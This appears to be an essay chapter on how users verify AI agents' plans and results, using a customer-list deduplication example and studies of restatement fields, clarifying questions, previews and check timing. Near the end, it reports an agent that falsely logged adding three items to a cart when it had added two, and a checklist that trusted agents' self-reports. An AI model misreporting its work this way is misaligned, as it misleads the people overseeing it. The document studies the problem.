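The field an entry appears in affects what the user takes it to mean. "Do not email customers" could be a non-goal or a constraint. As a non-goal, it means that emailing customers isn't one of the agent's aims, but the agent might still email a customer to ask which of her two addresses she prefers if that helps it achieve something else. Listing the entry as a constraint would forbid that email. The agent should therefore consider whether the user would object to the action even as a step toward the objective. If so, or if the agent can't tell, it should list the entry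 as a constraint.

The wording also needs care, because the newsletter is itself an email to customers. "I won't send anything to customers while I work on the list" avoids suggesting that the agent will stop Friday's mailing.

A more serious problem arises when an agent files a guess as a constraint. The agent could write "Match records by email address" under constraints, or "I'm assuming that records with the same email address belong to the same customer" under assumptions. Both lead to the same deletions. But constraints usually come from the user, the company or the law, so the manager may suppose that someone else chose the rule. If it is listed under assumptions, the manager can see that it came from the agent and may be wrong. Hallak and colleagues include this among their 19 types of failure, as a background belief that the model presents as if the user had supplied it.

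Approval makes this worse, as it did with the backup, because an agent that later finds Ana's second address may leave it alone to comply with the approved constraint.

In the original restatement, the user asked for the work "before Friday's newsletter", and the agent listed "Finish by Thursday evening" as a constraint. This inference is safe unless the newsletter goes out very early. To distinguish inferences from real requirements, the agent could label each entry with its source, such as "your request", "company policy" or "my guess". The user could then skim the entries that come from the request and spend more time on the guesses.

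### When the fields contradict each other

Splitting a restatement into parts allows a new kind of error, in which two parts disagree. Hallak and colleagues construct an example from the family-car request. In it, the model correctly lists under "facts" that the car must seat at least six passengers and cost at most $20,000. Under "hard constraints", it keeps the price limit but changes the minimum to five passengers.

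A parent who checks the facts will find them right and may stop there. But the model uses the constraints to decide which cars to consider, so it won't rule out five-seat cars. A parent who approves the whole text has said yes to both six and five, so it is unclear what they have approved. Each number also looks ordinary on its own.

Software can find this kind of error without knowing anything about the user. Hallak and colleagues' prototype extracts numbers from the request and from the constraints section, and flags any that differ by more than 10%. The price matches, but five differs from six by 16.7%, so the program flags the answer and gives it a score of 0.5 for getting one of two numbers right. The 10% allowance is too generous for many requirements. If someone asked for a bus with 20 seats and the constraints gave 19, the program would not flag the 5% difference. Hallak and colleagues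 themselves say that an agent has to meet the user's exact requirement.

They made up the example, so it doesn't show how often models change a number between fields. Their audit of real answers looked only at the final recommendations. Among 3,129 car recommendations from seven models, they confirmed that 34 conflicted with a drivetrain or transmission the user had required and that 356 complied. Most of the rest lacked enough evidence either way, so 34 is a minimum.

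An assistant read 140 structured answers and judged that 88 left something relevant out of the section on the user's facts. The missing information appeared elsewhere in the answer in 17 of those cases and nowhere in 69, and two were unclear. These numbers are rough, because one assistant made all the judgments and nobody validated them independently. If they are about right, users who find a gap in one field should check the others before objecting, although the information will usually be missing there too.

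Fields can also conflict without any number or word being out of place. Suppose the contacts restatement contains these three entries:

- Constraint: anyone who has opted out stays opted out.
- Constraint: keep the newest record from each set.
- Non-goal: no changes to any record that stays on the list.

Each sounds sensible, but for the customer whose opt-out appears only on the older record, no course of action satisfies all three.

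| What the agent does | Opt-out survives? | Newest record kept? | Kept record unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest record as it is | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the older record | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copies the opt-out to the newest record | Yes | Yes | No |

A program that compares numbers would find nothing wrong here, and a user reading line by line would probably approve every entry. The conflict appears only when someone applies the rules to this customer. An agent with access to the list can do that before asking for approval, then either tell the user which rule takes priority or ask. If it does neither, it will have to break one of three approved rules partway through the job, and the user won't have chosen which.

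### Templates that companies use

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a section on the *scope of autonomy*, a shared understanding between user and assistant of what the assistant may do on its own. OpenAI added this principle in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The text described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI has since announced two updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and listed no change to the principle in either, though both included small edits that it didn't itemize.

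A scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including time, money and access to data), and when the assistant must stop to ask. It can come from a product's design, as when a user sets a coding assistant to apply changes automatically, or from a conversation like the one about London. OpenAI wants scopes recorded in a partly structured form. Its example has fields for permitted tools, limits on those tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and additional details in free text. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

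The intent file from Anthropic's training material, described earlier, has a different emphasis.

| | OpenAI's scope of autonomy | Anthropic's intent file |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The sub-goals the assistant may pursue | The problem and the proposed outcome |
| Constraints | Acceptable side effects, tools, cost and time | Constraints |
| Assumptions | No part of their own | Open questions |
| Non-goals | No part of their own, but standing bans on high-risk activities | No part of their own |
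| When to stop | Points at which to ask, and a shutdown timer | No part of its own |

The difference reflects what each document is for. OpenAI designed its record so that a platform can validate and enforce it. A program can compare an agent's spending with a maximum cost and stop the agent at the limit, which directly supports premise 5. Anthropic's file is for people deciding what to build. It records the purpose by stating the problem alongside the outcome, which would help a reader notice if the outcome doesn't solve the problem.

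Neither template explicitly includes assumptions. Open questions come closest, but they cover what the agent knows nobody has settled, while an assumption is something the agent has already settled, perhaps wrongly.

In the January 2026 version of AP2, the protocol for purchases by agents, the agent writes its account of the prompt in plain language. The account can cover anything, but prose alone has no headings to remind the agent of what it has left out.

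The limits a platform can enforce most easily are also the least likely to reveal a misunderstanding. An agent could book the wrong London trip with permitted tools, within 24 hours and for less than $4,000. If the first meeting is at 9 a.m. on March 15, a flight landing at noon that day would satisfy every item on the list. The assistant knew the trip was for meetings but didn't mention when they started.

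OpenAI's template sets firmer rules than the others for what happens after approval. The assistant must keep to the agreed scope even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a broader scope would give much better results, it must ask the user. Any agents it delegates to must keep to the same scope. These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says its released models don't yet fully match the document.

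### Layout and the ability to judge

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested something close to the intuitive idea that people check a text more accurately when it is well organized. Some of the 62 participants were researchers who used formal methods, which specify what a system must do in mathematical logic, but most had little or no training in them.

The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and rules for the blue team, written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. For each of 30 sets of rules, they chose one of three answers: the rules guarantee that blue wins, no plan can satisfy the rules, or some plan satisfies them but lets blue lose. For example, a rule that blue must reach the flag within 20 moves doesn't prevent blue from running into an opponent on the way.

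Approving a restatement requires a similar judgment. Users who approve one accept everything the agent might do that fits it, so they have to consider whether any of those actions would be wrong.

Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%. But half the rule sets were valid, so someone who said "blue wins" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average participant.

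Participants called the rules valid more often than not, correctly when the rules guaranteed a win and incorrectly when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one plan that won. A reader who accepts "every element of the result is in both lists" because it fits the right answer makes the same mistake.

The researchers showed participants the rules as formulas, as indented English text with one statement per line, and as a decision tree. Format had no significant effect on accuracy. With 62 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected a large improvement from plain English. Participants still tended to prefer the text, so users' preference for a layout is poor evidence that it helps them find errors.

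Familiarity with formal methods helped, though its correlation with the score was fairly weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and equally confident in their wrong answers and their right ones. Siu and colleagues also describe a study in which students on a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in a formal language, 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations. People evidently understand the pieces of a specification much better than they see what it leaves open.

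A restatement in ordinary language should be easier to judge than rules for a game people have just learned. Users know what they want from their own customer list, and "keep the newest record" contains no nested logic. But they are similarly unpracticed in both cases. The tendency to approve may affect more than beginners, since Siu and colleagues also found it when they reanalyzed data from another study, in which students and researchers who already knew a similar notation judged whether specific sequences of events satisfied a formula.

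The experiment tested only how to arrange a fixed set of rules. A field for assumptions changes what the agent writes as well as where it appears. If a heading had prompted someone to add a missing rule, a participant might have noticed it, even one who found the English version no easier to judge. So the evidence counts against expecting much from tidy presentation, but leaves open whether the headings improve the content. Strong claims about readability also deserve some suspicion, because Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that said people can interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

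### How much more the user has to read

Suppose that of 1,000 restatements, 100 have a visible error in the objective and another 100 depend on a wrong assumption that the agent hasn't stated. Users catch 80 of the visible errors and none of the unstated ones. If adding an assumptions field reveals 40 of the wrong assumptions and users recognize half of those, they catch 20 more errors. But every added field also gives users more to read, which leaves less attention for the other entries.

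Suppose an added field prevents 20 errors, but the longer text lowers users' catch rate for 100 errors in the objective from 80% to 70%. Users then miss 10 more of those errors, so the field prevents 10 errors overall. If the rate falls to 60%, there is no net reduction in errors. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how adding a field can fail to improve the check as a whole, even if every statement in it is true and relevant.

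OpenAI recognizes the same tension. It wants a scope to resolve the most important uncertainties about the user's goals without unnecessary exchanges, whether during the user's first review or later. It also warns that a scope narrow enough to require constant confirmation could teach users to confirm everything.

To limit how much the user has to read, the agent could fill in all four fields but show only some of the entries. It would check what it can and drop the entries that turn out not to matter. For instance, it doesn't need to show the entry about the backup if it exports the list before deleting anything.

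Filling in a worksheet may not improve an agent's work. For 400 car requests, Hallak and colleagues placed a list of sentences from the user's request in the facts section of Llama-70B's answer. The model's recommendations matched a car named in online replies 22.0% of the time with the list and 22.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Matching an online reply is a weak measure of good advice, the model could rewrite the list, and Llama-70B is well behind current agents. Still, the result is a reason to test whether the fields change what an agent does before asking users to read them.

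For the contacts request, an agent that had worked through its plan and looked at the data might show the manager this:

| Field | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Objective | Remove duplicate contacts from the customer list so that nobody gets Friday's newsletter twice (my guess at the reason). |
| Constraints | Finish before the newsletter goes out (your request). Keep one record for each customer. Anyone who has opted out stays opted out (my guess). |
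| Assumptions | Records with the same name and phone number belong to one customer. People who share an address are separate customers, so their mailbox gets two copies. |
| Non-goals | Misspelled names stay as they are. |

The revised version has 75 words, compared with 47 in the original. From the extra 28 words, the manager can see how the agent identifies duplicates, what happens to opt-outs, and what the two partners will find in their mailbox. Both versions use the same headings, and an agent that skipped the work on the plan and the data would still produce the 47-word version under them.

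## Checks that ask for more than yes or no

The revised restatement of the contacts request gives the marketing manager much more information than the original did, but the agent still asks only for a yes. It could instead ask for a choice, a judgment about one example, or an answer in the manager's own words. These responses usually take more effort than a yes, but the manager is less likely to give them without thinking.

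Most products still rely on yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and finds that 15 ask users to approve individual operations while the agent works. It argues that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, but does not measure how users respond. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the twelve participants wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just answer yes or no, when the agent stopped for approval.

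| Check | In the contacts example | Faults it can expose | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between readings | "One contact per person, or one per email address?" | B, if the agent has thought of both readings | Comparing two rules |
| Concrete example | "Ana has a work record and a home record. Should I merge them?" | B, and also C or E with a suitable example | One judgment per example |
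| Clarifying question | "What should I do if only one of two records has an opt-out?" | B, C and E, if the agent knows what to ask | Writing an answer, and a delay |
| Preview | A list of the 412 records the agent would delete | A, and also B, C or E if the right records are shown | Looking through records |
| Expectation first | "Which list do you mean, and how many duplicates do you expect?" | A, and sometimes B or C | Thinking before there is anything to react to |

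None of these checks tells the manager whether the nightly backup exists (fault D).

### How much one answer can settle

Suppose the agent has thought of three meanings of "duplicate" and has an idea of how likely each is. It could test them on two pairs of records. In the first pair, both records are Ana's and have the same phone number, but one has her work address and the other has her home address. The second pair belongs to two customers named Ben Lee, who have different addresses and phone numbers.

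| What makes two records duplicates | Probability | Ana's two records | The two Ben Lees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same email address | 0.5 | Keep both | Keep both |
| Same name and phone number | 0.3 | Merge | Keep both |
| Same name | 0.2 | Merge | Merge |

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. To calculate it, add up p × log2(1/p) for each outcome, where p is the outcome's probability. The probabilities here are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49 bits.

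The agent could ask, "Do you mean records with the same email address?" The chance of a yes is one half, so a reliable answer provides exactly 1 bit. An average of 0.49 bits of uncertainty remains, because a yes leaves one reading and a no leaves two. The agent could instead show the manager Ana's two records and ask whether to keep both. A reliable answer again provides 1 bit, because this question also separates the first reading from the other two.

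An example therefore works better than a rule only if people answer it more reliably. Suppose that when the first reading is wrong, 30% of users reject the rule about email addresses but 90% reject the proposal to keep both of Ana's records, and that when the first reading is right, 5% reject either one. The answer about the rule then provides 0.09 bits, and the answer about Ana provides 0.62. These rates are invented, but a gap in that direction is plausible, because the manager can see at once that Ana is one customer but would have to think of someone with two addresses to judge the rule.

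By the same measure, asking only whether to "remove duplicate contacts" provides 0 bits of information, because users are equally likely to say yes under all three readings.

Offering all three readings as a choice could provide the full 1.49 bits in one answer, but the manager would have to compare three rules. Asking about examples one at a time takes 1.5 questions on average, because the question about Ana's records is enough half the time and the question about the Ben Lees is needed otherwise. With a choice, the manager can't simply say yes, but could still just click the first option. The choice should include "none of these", because all three readings could be wrong, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

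Measuring answers in bits also gives all mistakes equal weight. If the agent wrongly keeps both of Ana's records, she gets an extra newsletter, but the company loses a customer's details if the agent wrongly merges the Ben Lees. The agent might sensibly ask about the Ben Lees first, even though a reliable answer about them provides only 0.72 bits.

Asking about the two partners who share a mailbox would also distinguish the first reading from the others, but this manager may have no view on them, so the answer might not show what the manager meant by "duplicate" in the original request.

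### How TiCoder chooses its examples

TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, helps programmers check code that a language model writes from a short request, such as "Find the shared elements from two lists." It automatically looks for useful examples.

1. The model writes several candidate programs and a set of possible tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates produce different outputs, and gives priority to tests that use them.
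3. It shows the user a test, and the user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef".
4. It uses the answer to discard or rank the candidates, and then shows another test if necessary.

Suppose the model has written three candidates for the request about shared elements.

| Candidate program | Output for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | Output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Lists each shared value once | [2, 3] | [2] |
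| Keeps repeats that both lists contain | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| Always returns an empty list | [ ] | [ ] |

In Lahiri's example, the user approves [2, 3] as the output for the first pair of lists. That would eliminate the third candidate here, the program that satisfied the incomplete specification discussed earlier. The user then rejects [2, 2] for the second pair, which eliminates the second candidate. The user may not have thought about repeated values before seeing this test, so a test can expose an omission as well as an ambiguous word.

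Lahiri reports a small controlled study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code for benchmark problems. They were correct 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, so they still misjudged about one case in six. Their mental load also fell with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. The developers were checking solutions to set problems and could read lists of numbers easily. A marketing manager may be just as good at judging pairs of customers, but the study didn't test that.

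The third answer, "Undef", is presumably for inputs where the user doesn't require any particular output. An agent could offer the manager a similar answer for the partners who share a mailbox, so that the manager can leave the question open.

TiCoder's main weakness, shared by any method that compares several attempts, is that an error common to all the candidates doesn't prompt a question. If every program for the contacts request compares email addresses, the manager never gets a question about Ana. Generating more programs may not help, because one model is likely to make the same choice repeatedly.

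The agent could also find examples by searching the data for records that its rule treats as different but that match in some other way, such as by name and phone number. That search would find Ana even if all the candidates gave the same result for her.

Lahiri also describes a way to test a specification without asking the user anything. Software makes small changes to a correct result and checks whether the specification rejects each changed version. The more versions the specification rejects, the more complete it is. In one evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabeled and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

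An agent could use the same idea to find fault C. It would take a small sample of the customer list, work out an acceptable result, and blank its columns one at a time. When it blanked the opt-outs, it would find that nothing in the original restatement ruled out the damaged list. It could then ask the manager, "These rules would let this customer's opt-out disappear. Is that all right?" Trying every column would also turn up many gaps that don't matter, so the agent would still have to decide which to mention.

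The tests the developers approved could be rerun later. Similarly, the agent could check the finished customer list against the manager's answers about Ana and the Ben Lees. Software can check a specific answer about two records more easily than a general rule, so such checks support premise 5, that the agent acts on what the user approved.

### When agents ask, and what they gain

An open question can bring out an answer the agent hasn't thought of, but the agent first has to realize that it should ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by removing one or two details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from tasks that agents could otherwise complete or make good progress on. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing details mattered.

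The final set had 285 altered tasks. In one condition, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the missing details and answered only questions about them. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Type of task | Attempts in which it asked | Success without a user | Success with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Using software tools | 73% | 47% | 78% |
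| GPT-5.2 | Using software tools | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | Repairing software | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repairing software | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Repairing software | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Asking the user helped a great deal on the tool tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all of them when the request was complete. Its success rate fell by 53 percentage points when the request was incomplete, and asking questions recovered 31 of those points. But being able to ask is of little use to an agent that doesn't notice it is missing something. On the repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so its one-point drop must be chance.

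On the tool tasks, missing constraints did much more harm than missing context. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 37% of the time when a constraint was missing, and asking raised this to about 78%. When details of the context were missing, it succeeded 92% of the time, and asking did not help. An agent that can ask only a few questions would probably do better to ask about constraints than about background it can infer.

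GPT-5.2 often asked too much. A judge model found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they said the user was waiting to answer questions, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Less than half as many questions produced about two thirds of the gain, so the questions it dropped were probably less useful on average. The experiment didn't weigh the gains against the user's time, so it can't show which number of questions was best.

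The judge most often flagged the quality of the questions, mainly because agents packed several into one. But two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted the agent to save its questions for a single interruption. An agent could satisfy both by asking all its questions at once, with a separate space to answer each. In the weather program described earlier, the agent could then have seen that the user had skipped the question about cutoffs.

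These experiments tested requests with missing information, not requests that could be read two ways. But Pu and colleagues also replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", and found that agents often made confident, wrong assumptions about those details. Agents may have been more likely to notice the gap when a detail was missing altogether. "Duplicate" is vague in a similar way, since it gives the agent enough to start work and little reason to ask. Newer models may ask more or less often than the ones tested.

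### Asking what the user expects first

Before showing its restatement, the agent could ask the manager which list they mean, how many duplicates they expect and what must stay the same. A manager who writes "customers, maybe 20" would have good reason to stop when the agent proposes to delete 412 suppliers. Like the slate that helped voters check their ballots, the answer gives the manager something to check the restatement against, though here the manager writes it.

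It probably helps if the manager writes down their expectations before reading the agent's restatement, so that the text can't influence them. People who saw a pruned fault tree largely failed to allow for the missing branches, and a restatement could narrow a user's thinking in the same way. Asking "What must stay the same?" might also bring opt-outs to mind, though a manager who has never connected opt-outs with duplicates could easily answer "nothing much".

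A description of what someone expects can also reveal goals they left out of the request. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The person expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card, but it pays at once from the current account, which leads to overdraft fees. If the chatbot had first asked how the person expected it to pay, it would have learned about both the date and the card.

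Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on artificial planning problems, such as stacking blocks. Each model received some of a person's goals, the actual starting situation, what the person believed that situation was, and the plan the person expected, and had to name all the goals, including the missing ones. No model asked a question until the researchers told it to. Another language model then answered for the person.

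Asking questions helped in some cases and hurt in others. With one version of the instructions, Gemma-4-26B identified all of the person's goals and no others in 13% of the block problems before asking questions and 42% after. By the same measure, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers, and the share of its answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from 5% to 34%.

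The simulated person's answers may explain part of the decline. Sometimes they were false, for instance when it said the list of goals was complete and it wasn't. At other times it listed the missing goals, which made the task too easy. Real users give misleading answers too. A manager who expects 20 duplicates may be remembering last year's list, so a difference between 20 and 412 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the agent is wrong.

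Asking for expectations also requires more effort from the user than most of the other checks, because the user has nothing to react to. Like the MyScholarQA users mentioned earlier, a manager would probably dislike doing this for a routine weekly cleanup. The effort is easier to justify when the task is unfamiliar or hard to undo.

### What a preview shows and hides

A preview, or *dry run*, shows what the agent would do to the real data without changing it. If the agent has the wrong list, the manager will see suppliers' names instead of customers' names. The agent can also work on a copy, so nobody needs a backup until the copy replaces the original.

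The manager is unlikely to read all 412 records, so it matters which ones are shown. If nine of them contain an opt-out that would be lost, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 20 has only about a 36% chance of including any of the nine. Even then, the manager has to notice the opt-out among the other details. Putting the nine records first and highlighting their opt-outs avoids both problems.

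A list of deletions can't reveal fault B, because the agent will keep both of Ana's records and so neither appears on the list. To expose the fault, the preview also has to show similar records that the agent plans to keep.

A preview can also look right when the program behind it is wrong. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping website where a customer enters a promotional code and sees "Discount applied!" The program calculates the new total but neither displays nor saves it. Someone who clicks the button and reads the message could easily conclude that the feature works.

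Their system, FlowCheck, lets people without programming experience state what should happen by clicking on parts of the website. The user chooses the "Apply" button as the action and the total as the thing that should change. FlowCheck turns this into a constraint:

P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

Here *A* is the user's action, *w* means the program writes a value, and *r* means it reads one. The formula requires that clicking the button always update the total using the promotional code. The only permitted values are 1 for "always" and 0 for "never", so no statistics are involved despite the notation. FlowCheck then searches the code for any route from the click that fails to update the total, and checks where the new value comes from. The user can review the constraints as lines drawn on the website between each action and its effects.

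A stored constraint combines a statement the user can inspect with a check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. It could also keep later changes from breaking the constraint. Vir and colleagues had three coding systems build an event scheduler, and all three at first followed the rule that a speaker could have only one slot. After a request to allow several speakers per slot, all three dropped that rule, although the request doesn't conflict with it. Checking against a stored constraint could have caught the change, if the rule could be written in a form the checker supports.

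Vir and colleagues tested FlowCheck on four websites with 30 deliberately introduced faults. It found all 30 and raised no false alarms, while language models looking for bugs found at most 26. The comparison favors FlowCheck because it had constraints that the faults were designed to break, whereas the models had at most a list of features and some edge cases to check. The evaluation also didn't test whether users state the right constraints. If a user forgets to say that the website must save the discount, FlowCheck won't check for it.

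FlowCheck's constraints could fully express and check only 11 of the 23 faults that Vir and colleagues found in an earlier study of websites built by AI. The constraints deal with where information goes, so they wouldn't reveal whether "duplicate" means the same person or the same address.

### How often to check during a task

A check at the start can't cover decisions that arise later, and a check at the end may come after the agent has built a lot of work on an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a problem of minimizing total task time.

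In an initial study, eight people supervising agents followed a common pattern. They looked at the result, searched the earlier steps for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point. Checking more often takes more of the user's time but leaves fewer steps to search and redo.

Their model calculates the expected time from the last verified step, *i*, to the end of the task if the next check comes after step *j*:

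T(i, j) = time to check j + P(no error) × best(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [time to find, correct and redo + best(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* since the last check at which the first error could have occurred, and *best* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A program starts at the final step and works backward to find the timing that minimizes the total.

In the shopping task tested, the agent had eight steps. Each took 20 seconds and had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the chance that all eight are right is 0.875^8, or 34%. If the first step is wrong and the user finds out at the end, the agent spends 160 seconds redoing the work. A check after the fourth step would cut that to 80 seconds.

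Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people checked at the times the model recommended, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Most of the benefit came from early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. It fell by about 2% for errors in the middle and rose by 4.5% for late ones. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

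The result supports checking early, but it is about time rather than how many errors people catch. The model assumes that once a user has verified a step, everything before it is right. If the user misses an error at the first check, later searches start after that check and won't find it. The participants also had good reason to be alert, since six of the seven tasks contained an error.

Even in the study of eight people, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 tasks. Two of these were hotel bookings in which it was unclear what counted as an error. For example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. The other three were in the cooking game, where participants saw that something had gone wrong but missed the first mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself. More frequent checks might have helped with the game, but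 they wouldn't have settled whether the hotel was acceptable.

People can also misjudge when they need to check. Many participants in the larger study considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. Scheduling checks by actual error rates could therefore annoy users even when it helps them.

In the contacts example, the most important check is the one just before the agent deletes anything, even if a check elsewhere would save more time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time. They suggest adding other factors and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

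### Checking the finished work

Users can judge a finished result without imagining it, but they still need a good way to inspect it. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people whether answers that an agent had already produced were correct. The researchers compared a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions.

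| What people saw | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart emphasized that process, which may be why it did worst. But each format came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap. In the better-controlled third study, adding a list of requirements and assumptions made little difference to accuracy. But people who recognized a wrong answer were faster with the list, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 without it.

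The list could also be wrong, because the researchers prepared it from the agent's own account of its work. A requirement got a green check mark if the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. Such an account misled a participant in the first study who had asked for extra items in a food order. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three things to the cart, and the participant believed it, though the cart contained only two.

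For the contacts request, the manager would do better to check the list itself than the agent's report. If the agent finishes on Thursday evening, the manager could look up a few customers in the mailing system before Friday's newsletter goes out. Ana's name would bring up two records, and a customer who had opted out would show up as a recipient. The manager could still fix both errors before the mailing, but could not recover anything the agent had deleted without a backup of the old list.
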